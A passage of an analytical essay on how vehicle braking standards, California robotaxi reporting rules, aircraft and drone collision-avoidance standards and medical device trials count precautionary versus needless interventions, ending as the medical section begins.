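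Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) covers automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars and light trucks. A person drives, and the system brakes only when a crash is imminent. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out both kinds of test.

In the no-contact tests, the car approaches a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin. It must warn the driver and then brake so that it never touches the target. If the dummy vehicle is stationary, the test speed can be as high as 80 km/h if the driver doesn't brake, or 100 km/h if the driver does. Other tests use a dummy vehicle that is moving more slowly or brakes suddenly, or mannequins that cross the road or move along it. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in the dark.

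The two false-activation tests both take place in daylight at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart, which leaves a typical car about 1.3 metres on each side. The car fails if it automatically adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. That is about 2.5 m/s², half of what the EU allows an automated vehicle when it meets a harmless object. A car that automatically braked at 2.4 m/s² for the last two seconds before the plate would lose about 17 km/h and still pass.

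The limit applies only to braking. If a collision warning sounds as the car nears the plate, the test driver lifts off the accelerator and the test continues. A needless warning therefore doesn't cause the car to fail, although drivers may learn to ignore a system that gives frequent needless warnings.

Manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small-volume makers a year later. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although its headline reads *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The manufacturers' association has also challenged the standard in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS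 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the case had been on hold since February 2025.

### Does a no-contact rule cause needless braking?

A car that must stop short of an obstacle has to start braking while there is still time for something else to happen. If it travels at speed v and can decelerate at a, it must start when the time left before a collision is no less than

$$\frac{v}{2a}$$

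To avoid hitting an obstacle, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must start about 0.9 seconds before it would hit it at 50 km/h, and about 1.4 seconds before at 80 km/h. The time a driver needs to swerve hardly depends on speed. Moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h, then, the car can wait until the driver has almost lost the chance to steer round the obstacle, but at 80 km/h it has to brake half a second earlier. This simple calculation ignores the time the brakes take to build up pressure, but it explains Honda and Nissan's complaint about the proposed standard. NHTSA's final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024), records their view that the tests ignored the trade-off between braking and evasive steering.

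NHTSA's reply to petitions (2024), published that November under the same title, records other objections. Toyota argued that no system can predict what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen pointed out that a pedestrian may change course to avoid the car, in which case early braking would be unnecessary and could cause a rear-end collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' association, submitted a simulation in which a car had only 0.35 seconds to respond to a previously hidden pedestrian, less time than a human driver behind it would need to react.

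The braking in Volkswagen's example may be justified caution rather than a false activation, because a competent driver might also have braked for a pedestrian walking into the car's path. NHTSA describes a false positive as braking when no crash is imminent, which leaves unclear whether braking counts as one if the pedestrian then steps back.

NHTSA called the manufacturers' fears largely speculative because none of the companies had shown that needless braking would become more common. The agency had no figures of its own either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that cars built to the new standard would brake needlessly as often as current cars do. It admitted that the estimated benefits would be smaller without this assumption. But it put those benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs and thought extra rear-end collisions were unlikely to cancel them. That is a reasonable case for the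 standard, but it doesn't establish how much needless braking the standard will cause.

Toyota and Volkswagen suggested allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that doing so in the pedestrian tests would result in an additional 2,192 minor, 31 moderate and three serious injuries and one death a year. The change would also do little to prevent early braking. A car allowed to hit the obstacle at 10 km/h can start braking only about half a metre later than one that must stop, which is a delay of about 0.02 seconds at 80 km/h.

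The allowance would mainly help with small variations between test runs, which manufacturers also raised directly. They asked that a car pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, so a single contact fails the car. A car that avoids contact in 95 per cent of runs would pass the five-out-of-seven test more than 99 per cent of the time, but would complete seven runs without contact only about 70 per cent of the time. The simplest way for manufacturers to gain margin is to make the car brake a little earlier, and this is the most plausible way the no-contact rule could increase needless braking.

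In 2024 NHTSA was confident that manufacturers could meet the standard. One car had avoided contact in nearly all of NHTSA's tests, and in separate tests by an insurers' institute, the share of cars that always avoided a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h had risen from 10 to 56 per cent in one model year. By November 2026 NHTSA said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected", and that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in poor light. It also asked the public for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which both sides had lacked in 2024.

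### Investigations into unexpected braking

NHTSA told the manufacturers that two false-activation tests could not cover every cause of needless braking, and that it would deal with the rest through its power to investigate defects and order recalls. The Alliance thought it unfair to punish a manufacturer for a side effect of meeting the standard. NHTSA replied that the standard does not require needless braking, which is an engineering failure, and that good intentions are no defence to a recall.

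The agency had already dealt with such cases. In February 2022 it began investigating about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months that they had braked unexpectedly while driver assistance was on. The same month it began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas based on 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. It later widened the Honda investigation to about three million vehicles. Mazda had recalled some 35,000 cars in 2019 because their software could detect obstacles that weren't there.

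These cases show that needless braking occurs on public roads and that a regulator will act on it, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens. Fewer than one Tesla in a thousand drew a complaint, but most drivers who are startled by their brakes never write to a federal agency. Complaints also reflect what the driver saw, so they can't establish whether the car had detected something real. The hard-braking reports that California now collects can't establish this either.

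Unlike a track test, the defect process allows an inquiry into why each car braked. However, it begins only after the cars are on sale, and nobody complains to NHTSA about a car that failed to slow for a child who might have run out but didn't. A manufacturer worried about recalls therefore has a reason to reduce needless braking, but much less reason to preserve precautionary braking when the danger is uncertain.

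### What passing both kinds of test leaves open

Suppose a car brakes whenever its estimate of the chance of a collision exceeds some threshold. In the no-contact scenes a collision is certain unless somebody acts, and in the false-activation scenes there is nothing to hit. With perfect perception, a car with a threshold of 10 per cent and a car with a threshold of 90 per cent would both pass every test. They would behave very differently towards the half-hidden figure by the van, but none of the standard's tests would reveal that difference.

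Because perception is never perfect, the false-activation tests do affect caution. If a radar system estimates a 30 per cent chance that the steel plate is an obstacle, the developer must set the braking threshold above 30 per cent to pass. The car will then not brake for a child it estimates is 20 per cent likely to run out. A better sensor might put the plate at 5 per cent, which would let the developer set the threshold low enough to brake for the child. As with Drone L, the test gives the same credit for reducing caution as for improving the hardware, which costs more.

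FMVSS 127 comes closest to testing an ambiguous scene in its two tests with parked cars. In one, a child mannequin runs out from behind the cars, and the vehicle does not have to react until the child appears. In the other, the pass-through test, nobody runs out, and the standard forbids only fairly hard braking. A vehicle that slowed for the parked cars in both tests, as a careful driver might, would get no credit for it, though it would not fail the pass-through test if it slowed gently enough.

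### Euro NCAP's 2026 tests

Euro NCAP, which gives European cars their safety star ratings, does not certify vehicles, but manufacturers care a great deal about how it rates them. Its frontal braking tests are more varied than the American ones but also more one-sided. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) defines each scenario as a collision that happens if nobody brakes, such as a car striking a child who runs out from behind an obstruction, and none of them is a harmless scene like the steel plate.

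The main change for 2026 is a wider range of dangerous scenes. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes a test in which the car ahead brakes, which used to have four cases and now covers eleven combinations of speed and seven points of impact. Usually about 80 per cent of the marks go to a standard range of conditions, 10 per cent to a harder range, and 10 per cent to what Euro NCAP calls robustness layers, which are realistic complications such as darkness, glare or roadside clutter. Manufacturers predict how their cars will perform with some of these complications, and Euro NCAP checks a random selection.

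Euro NCAP changed its tests because some manufacturers had tuned their systems to perform well in the old ones and not in real traffic, Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express in *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings*. He said small changes to a test had a "tremendous effect" on the results.

More variety makes it harder for a car to pass by recognising a particular test, but it does little about needless braking. A draft list of complications includes a bin beside the road and a second pedestrian who stands still about a metre from the one who crosses. These additions could show that clutter makes a car miss a pedestrian in danger. To find out whether the car would brake for the bin or the bystander alone, Euro NCAP would have to run the scene again without the crossing pedestrian. Palao and colleagues report more attention to interventions that drivers find annoying, but mainly in systems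 that steer a car back into its lane.

Euro NCAP's frontal tests do not penalize cautious braking, or a good deal of unwarranted braking. A manufacturer seeking stars can therefore gain by making the brakes more sensitive, and has to rely on customers, recalls and other rules to learn when they are too sensitive.

### When Waymo's car would not enter the conflict

All these tests assume that the car will get into a dangerous situation before it reacts. In *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, Schnelle, Kusano and fellow engineers at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, ran some of the hardest Euro NCAP and NHTSA tests for driver-assistance systems on a track, using the company's automated car. They could not carry out most of these tests as designed, because the car slowed down before the conflict began.

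In one test, a child mannequin runs out from behind two parked vehicles. The mannequin has to start some way back to reach the right speed, and Waymo's sensors spotted it before the vehicles hid it. The car kept track of the mannequin and slowed in advance. In a similar test with a cyclist, the sensors could see between, over and under the parked vehicles. In another test, a car ahead was supposed to change lanes and reveal a stationary vehicle, but Waymo's sensors had already detected that vehicle over the roof of the car ahead.

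The engineers changed the tests until the car could no longer avoid the conflict. They added vehicles to block its view and put objects underneath them to hide the mannequin's feet. For the lane-change test, they used a taller lead vehicle. They also removed a junction and a stop sign from the car's digital map and covered the signs on the track, because the car had been slowing for those too. In the test where another car cuts in, they shortened the gap from 7.5 metres to as little as three. The car avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes.

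Schnelle and colleagues describe some of the early slowing as "proactive" and some as "spurious". Proactive slowing was a response to a mannequin that the car had seen. Spurious slowing included cases where the car passed parked vehicles and couldn't tell whether they were parked or standing in a traffic lane. This was a nuisance for the test team on an empty track, but a competent driver might also slow down on a street without lane markings. The label "spurious" therefore depends partly on the engineers' need for the car to keep its speed.

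The FMVSS 127 test procedure has the same need. From five seconds before the expected impact, the test driver must keep the car within 1.6 km/h of the test speed until the car issues a warning or, in the pedestrian tests, starts to brake. An automated car that slowed at 0.1 g would leave that range in less than half a second, without reaching the 0.15 g that counts as the start of braking. The run would be invalid, even though the car had begun to slow down as a careful driver would.

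An invalid run does not count as a failure, but it can still put a cautious car at a disadvantage. If a regulator insists on a valid result, the developer must either help keep the car from seeing the child early, as Waymo's engineers did, or supply a version that drives past parked vehicles at full speed. Testing with the view blocked is useful because a car should also be able to stop for a child it could not have seen earlier. However, this test measures emergency reactions and leaves out the early slowing that prevented an emergency in the original scene. A fairer procedure would count that slowing as a success and then run the harder scene as a separate test.

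Waymo has an interest in concluding that these tests don't suit automated vehicles, since it proposes its own programme of simulation and road testing instead. The campaign also had no human drivers for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the early slowing was justified. But the main finding doesn't depend on trusting Waymo's judgement, because a car can't earn credit for staying out of danger in a test that begins with it a second or two from a collision.

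### How ACAS X decides when to alert

Engineers who design collision avoidance for aircraft deal with early precaution more explicitly, because they have to choose how heavily to penalize a needless alert. Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA sponsored a family of successors called ACAS X, with versions for airliners, large drones and small drones.

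ACAS X works from a table that engineers compute in advance. They start with a model of how two aircraft might move over the next few seconds, including the chance that either will turn or change its rate of climb. They then assign a penalty to each event. The penalty for a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, is by far the largest. Giving an alert, strengthening it or reversing it from "climb" to "descend" carries a much smaller penalty. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and finds the action with the lowest expected penalty for each combination of height, vertical speed and time remaining. In flight, the system looks up its current situation in the table about once a second.

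Working backwards lets the system compare alerting now with alerting later. Suppose the chance of a near collision is 1 in 1,000 if nobody acts, and an immediate alert cuts it to 1 in 10,000. If the system waits ten seconds, 95 per cent of the time it will be clear that the aircraft will miss each other and no alert is needed. In the other 5 per cent of cases the system alerts late, and the overall chance of a near collision with waiting is 1.5 in 10,000. Each alert carries a penalty of 1 point.

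| | Expected cost if a near collision costs 10,000 | Expected cost if it costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Never alert | 10 | 100 |
| Alert now | 2 | 11 |
| Wait ten seconds, then decide | 1.55 | 15.05 |

The system should wait at the lower cost but alert at once at the higher cost, even though 19 out of 20 such alerts will look unnecessary afterwards. The best choice switches from waiting to alerting at 19,000 points. As with Chow's rule, the costs determine how much risk justifies an action, but here they also determine how long to wait for better information.

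The costs are design settings and don't measure how bad a collision would be. Engineers try a set of costs, run very large numbers of simulated encounters, count the near collisions and alerts, and adjust the costs if either number is too high. Too many alerts are a safety problem because pilots who have had several unnecessary ones may respond slowly to the next. Each avoidance manoeuvre can also take an aircraft towards a third one.

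The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards for aircraft collision avoidance systems limit both collision risk and nuisance alerts. The risk ratio, which is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it, must be no more than 0.18 when the other aircraft has no such system. Nuisance alerts must be no more than 6 per cent of all instructions to manoeuvre, or 8 per cent if the aircraft was already climbing or descending at more than 400 feet per minute.

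Its definition of a nuisance allows a wide margin for caution. An instruction is not a nuisance if, without it, the aircraft would have come within 750 feet vertically and 1.2 nautical miles horizontally (two nautical miles at higher altitudes). Even the shorter horizontal distance is nearly 15 times the 500 feet that defines a near collision. The system can therefore stay within its limit while giving pilots many instructions that turn out not to have prevented anything.

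### Risk ratios for drones

A drone without a pilot on board needs some way to detect other aircraft and keep clear of them. ASTM F3442, an industry standard for smaller drones, sets maximum ratios for near mid-air collisions and for losses of "well clear", meaning the drone comes within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of a crewed aircraft.

| Other aircraft | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
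|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position or carries a transponder | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does neither | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The ratio counts needless manoeuvres only when they cause a near collision. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters would end in a near collision without the system. With it, 150 still do, and the drone's manoeuvres cause 20 new ones in encounters that would have been safe. The ratio is 170/1,000, or 0.17, and the drone passes. If the manoeuvres cause 40 new ones, the ratio is 0.19 and the drone fails the requirement for encounters with aircraft that have a transponder.

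However, a needless manoeuvre that harms nobody doesn't raise either ratio. A drone that landed whenever it detected an aircraft several miles away would score very well on both but complete few deliveries. Those landings could make it fail the FAA's durability and reliability test, so a maker that has to satisfy both requirements would do better to design a drone that avoids traffic by turning or changing height and then completes its flight.

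RTCA DO-365, an American standard for larger drones, limits unnecessary alerts by timing and by the distance of the other aircraft. It treats an encounter as hazardous if the other aircraft is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically in about 35 seconds or less. The system must first alert the remote pilot to act an average of at least 55 seconds before the hazard begins, and give a more urgent warning at least 25 seconds before. It must not alert if the other aircraft stays outside a larger zone that DO-365 defines around the hazard.

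Between the two boundaries, the system may alert or stay silent without penalty. FMVSS 127 also leaves doubtful cases unscored, but only because it doesn't test any. DO-365 defines where doubtful cases begin and end, so a developer can build in some caution knowing beforehand that it won't be marked as an error. But DO-365 doesn't reward the more cautious of two systems within that range, and a manufacturer whose customers dislike alerts can choose the one that alerts less.

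## Takeovers, stalled vehicles and hard braking as measures of vehicles in service

Nobody can decide in advance which scenes on a public road will call for braking, so for more than a decade California counted "disengagements", which are easier to log. A disengagement is usually a test driver taking over from the automated driving system. The state set no pass mark, but journalists, campaigners and the companies themselves compared the counts, and a company could improve its count by being less careful.

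### Which takeovers counted

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a reportable takeover, which was one where the technology had failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Companies had to report these takeovers for vehicles on testing permits but not for those in commercial service.

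Much of the caution in these counts was the test driver's. A driver who takes over because a cyclist is wobbling is being careful, whether or not the car was about to do something wrong. The car's caution also affected the counts, because software that hands over control at the slightest doubt about a sensor produces more reported failures than software that carries on.

In its report for the year to November 2016, Waymo (2016) said its test drivers "err on the side of caution" and take over if they have any doubt about the car or about a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle nearby. They also took over to make the ride smoother or help traffic flow. The cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but Waymo reported only 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles.

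To help decide which takeovers mattered for safety, Waymo replayed them in a simulator that predicted what the car would have done if the driver hadn't stepped in. Engineers need these predictions, but they are a weaker basis for a public count because the company builds the simulator and decides which takeovers are significant. A company that looked only for simulated collisions could dismiss a takeover even if the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

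Waymo's reported takeover rate fell by 75 per cent from the previous period, to 0.20 per thousand miles from 0.80. About 95 per cent of that fall came from a drop in failures that the software detected in itself. The rate of takeovers that drivers made for safety fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. As a measure of how well the cars drove, the overall rate suggests much more improvement than the drivers' interventions do.

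### How the counts became a ranking

When California released 11 companies' reports in 2017, Korosec (2017) presented them in Fortune as a way to check the companies' claims about how they compared with competitors. Claims Journal (2020) called the figures the only standardised measure of the technology. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used them in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* to argue that the cars still needed human drivers.

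Companies objected to the measure but also advertised their results. Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, said that its drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy or caution, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He also argued that the measure led companies to test in easier places. Cruise still publicised its 2020 average of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles, according to The Robot Report, and described its result for the last three months as a tenfold improvement on the year before.

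An invented example shows how little we may learn from such figures. Three companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each. In each company's test, drivers have 100 uneasy moments, five of which would end in a collision if nobody stepped in. Company P's drivers take over every time, and it reports all 100 takeovers. Company Q's drivers do the same, but it reports only the five that would have ended in a collision according to its simulator. Company R's drivers wait until the danger is obvious, so they take over only 20 times and are too late once. R reports all 20 takeovers.

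| | Takeovers | Reported | Miles per reported takeover | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Company Q | 100 | 5 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Company R | 20 | 20 | 5,000 | 1 |

P is as safe as Q and safer than R, but it ranks last. It could rank above R by telling its drivers to wait a little longer, which would put other people on the road at risk.

Companies differed in what they reported. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some left out manual takeovers they considered unnecessary, and that the threshold for an automatic handover could change. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched collision reports with disengagement reports for 2015 to 2019 and found that some takeovers mentioned in the collision reports were missing from the disengagement reports. This is good evidence of inconsistent reporting, but it doesn't show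 that any test driver avoided taking over to protect a company's figures. That would be much harder to establish, because a takeover that never happened leaves no record.

Templeton (2022), in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, wanted companies to tell drivers to take over whenever anything seemed frightening, without those takeovers making the companies' figures look worse. He suggested sorting takeovers into classes, including those where the car was too cautious and those where the driver's worry turned out to be misplaced. He admitted that it would be hard to ensure everyone measured the same way without audits.

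California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had never endorsed the ranking. When it released the last full year's figures, it said in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Lin, Guo and colleagues argue more generally in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that a regulator can record an event accurately without measuring the ability that readers infer from it. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a busy city centre may report more takeovers even as its software improves.

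### System failures replace disengagements

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports in the rules it finalised on 28 April 2026. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV objected that the old rules had required reports of any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". It wanted data that reflected performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

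That overstates what the old rule required. Waymo's 2016 report quotes the DMV as saying that it had worded the definition to exclude "each common or routine disengagement". The problem was that each company decided for itself which takeovers were needed for safety.

Companies must now report each time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded. The company must give the cause and can't leave out a failure even if a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless. Company Q would lose its main way of reducing its count, at least where something had malfunctioned.

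The new definition protects a careful test driver better than the old one did. Ten of Waymo's 124 disengagements in 2016 were responses to reckless road users, and a company would probably not have to report such disengagements now if its system was working properly.

However, a test driver's precaution can also be evidence that the car took none. Suppose a car keeps its speed as it approaches the half-hidden figure by the van, and the test driver brakes. If the software worked as intended, the company can say that nothing malfunctioned and report nothing, even though the developers may have made the car not cautious enough. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), worked with the city's police and fire departments before commenting on the draft. It didn't necessarily oppose replacing disengagements but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one.

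### When companies must report hard braking

Companies testing vehicles must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A report is due when the automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and the car loses at least 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. The EU uses the same 5 m/s² as its limit on braking for harmless objects, but California counts braking for any reason, including a pedestrian in the road. California sets no maximum number of events.

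Companies worried that the public would misread reports of "benign safety maneuvers", according to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The DMV therefore limited the hard-braking reporting requirement to faster roads, where it thought unexpected braking was more likely to cause a collision. SFMTA agreed that hard braking could reflect either excellent or unduly risky driving, but it objected to the speed threshold. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has almost no roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, so there would probably be no reports from the city where companies had done most of their automated driving. SFMTA asked the DMV to require reports of at least all hard braking for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

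The braking threshold penalises early precaution less than the old takeover count did. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in about 53 metres without triggering a report, while one that waits and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in about 27 metres but triggers one. A developer who wants fewer reports can therefore make the car slow gently whenever it detects a possible danger. A car that keeps its speed also avoids a report if the danger comes to nothing, but sooner or later it will have to brake hard or will hit someone, and its company has to report collisions too.

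The company must state what kind of object the system identified as the reason for braking, or that it identified none. This should help the DMV find cars that brake for nothing, but it won't reveal every false activation. If the system misclassifies a bin as a child, the report will list a person.

The reporting duty doesn't cover commercial service, so a company has to report hard braking by a prototype with a test driver, but not by a robotaxi carrying paying passengers.

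### Why immobilisation reports can miss the reason for a stop

Vehicle immobilisation is the closest measure to a count of precautionary stops by driverless cars. Companies must report it both in testing and in commercial service. The DMV defines it as a stop in an active travel lane after which the car can't continue driving and someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely, so a car that waits for a pedestrian and then moves off is not immobilised.

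The monthly report covers how long the car was stopped and who moved it. It also covers whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. The report doesn't have to give the reason the car stopped. A stop for a fallen power cable will therefore look much the same as a stop caused by a computer crash, if someone has to drive both cars away. In 2023, according to the Assembly paper, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Those stops would also count, although driving on with an unknown object on the bonnet would hardly have been better.

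The old problem could therefore return in a different form, because fewer reports may mean that a company's cars are more capable or that they are more likely to drive past a cable. The consequences could also be greater. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now also cut a company's fleet, hours or area, so it could restrict service after a month with many immobilisations even if the company had not exceeded any published limit.

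SFMTA worried that companies would report too little. It pointed out that a car might wait 10, 20 or 30 minutes for advice from a remote assistant, who doesn't drive the car, without the company treating the car as unable to continue. SFMTA also disliked the words "active travel lane", because companies might decide for themselves that the space outside a fire station wasn't active.

Whether a stop counts thus depends partly on how it ends rather than on how much harm it does. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives off by itself may not count, but a car that rightly stops for a cable does count if someone has to move the car. A company can reduce its count by helping stuck cars promptly, which is good for everybody, or by pressing its remote assistants to send cars on when the assistants aren't sure it is safe.

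### How stopping can endanger other people

San Francisco's agencies had practical reasons for wanting these stops counted. In December 2025 a large power cut put out the city's traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the Assembly paper, they eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and Waymo later updated its software to handle dark signals better. The paper cites this as an example of immobilisation, but cars that finished their trips without a human driver wouldn't meet the DMV's definition of it.

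A human driver can treat a dead traffic signal as a stop sign and take turns with other traffic. A car that can't do this may be right to stop, which makes this ability-limited caution. One such stop is a nuisance, but cars with the same software are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time. During a power cut, they may block roads when ambulances most need them clear. Counting each stop separately would miss that danger, so there is good reason to ask whether several cars were stuck together.

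The city had complained about stalled cars for years. In January 2023, its county transportation authority described emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked lanes for anywhere from minutes to hours. That August, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet after its vehicles had stalled at junctions and blocked emergency crews. SFMTA reported that firefighters and police had waited up to 90 minutes for a company to deal with its cars, including when several were blocking an emergency response.

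In one case, firefighters reached an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped in a line nearby. The crew couldn't tell whether the cars would stay stopped, so they had to build barriers to protect themselves and the injured. People nearby can rely on a stop only if they know it will last. The DMV had proposed requiring an external indicator to show when a car would remain stopped, but it removed the requirement after the industry objected.

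Moving off can be far worse than staying stopped. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The car stopped but then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. A rule that pushes cars to clear the lane quickly therefore needs an exception for a car that may have someone underneath it.

Hard braking can also hurt people behind the car. The Assembly paper cites research in which rear-end collisions made up 58 per cent of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. It also describes a federal investigation of Cruise over inappropriate hard braking and the rear-end collisions it caused. NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024 after a software recall. The investigation is stronger evidence, because the 58 per cent figure alone doesn't show that the cars braked needlessly. A driver who follows too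 closely can also hit a car that brakes for a child.

### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because some had failed to stop, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco.

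Waymo said that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV could act without either, because its rules allow immediate action if there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation can finish. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had now halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026.

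A car that drives round a police officer isn't immobilised, needn't brake hard and may not have malfunctioned. If it hits nobody, the incident needn't appear in any of the monthly reports on failures, stops, braking or collisions. The main other record is a notice of noncompliance, which police have been able to issue since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but an officer has to notice the violation and have time to write it up.

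SFMTA had warned about this behaviour 11 months before the ban. It told the DMV that motorcycle and traffic officers frequently saw automated vehicles pull around them as they tried to close a road, and that such events were difficult to document. Police escorting dignitaries had resorted to parking a motorcycle in front of each driverless car. The city could count cars that stood still for an hour much more easily than cars that drove past an officer in a few seconds. A regulator that relies mainly on counts will therefore tend to notice excessive caution sooner than insufficient caution, unless somebody films the car that kept going, as a driver did on Highway 280.

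### Waymo's more assertive driving

A year before the ban, Waymo had said it wanted its cars to be bolder. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director at the company, described the aim as making them "confidently assertive", which he said was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He added that cars which are too passive become disruptive. One regular passenger, quoted in an extract on Human Progress, had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture, but now found that Waymo's cars manoeuvred as well as a human driver's, or better.

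Other people noticed less welcome changes. A pedestrian told the Journal that a Waymo car began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it. In KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a broadcast interview with the Journal's reporter, the host described abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

Ludwick gave reasons related to traffic and growth. Nothing he said suggests that Waymo was responding to a certification score or to the DMV's counts, and the new immobilisation reports didn't yet exist. Passengers and other drivers can push a company to make its cars drive more assertively, even without pressure from a regulator. There is also no evidence that the change caused the freeway incidents. A car may enter a closed lane because it drives too assertively or because it doesn't recognise the closure.

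### Injury crashes compared with human drivers

Comparing injury rates avoids some of these problems. A car that prevents an injury by stopping has a lower injury rate, even if no one can prove afterwards that the stop was necessary. Waymo reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

That large difference counts strongly against the idea that Waymo's cars are generally reckless. Its actual size depends on what "comparable" means. Lin and colleagues, discussing a Waymo study of 7.14 million driverless miles, explain that the human benchmark has to match the cars' locations, road types and driving conditions. Only Waymo has complete mileage data, and it has an interest in the result. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, considered the question still open in January.

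Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are much rarer. Lin and colleagues note that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

An injury rate also leaves out some harm from both too much caution and too little. If a stalled car delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death doesn't count as a crash. Neither does a near miss with a road worker in a closed lane. A rate averaged over several software versions can't show whether injuries became more or less common after the company made its cars more assertive. To find out, a regulator would need the mileage and injuries for each version on similar roads.

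## Medical AI: how trials count the cases a device declines to judge

Unlike engineers judging a stop on a public road, investigators in a medical trial can find out who was at risk. They still have to decide how to count patients for whom the software gives no result. Withholding a result when a photograph of an eye is blurred is a sensible precaution, since a guess might send home somebody whose sight is at risk. But a missing result is neither right nor wrong, and how investigators count it can change whether a device meets the trial's goals.

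### How a device passes on two measures

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives the formulas for sensitivity (finding the ill) and specificity (clearing everyone else):

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

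TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative results. FN is the number of people with the condition whom the test clears, and FP is the number of people without it whom the test reports as ill. A device needs both high sensitivity and high specificity, because software that reported disease in everybody would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

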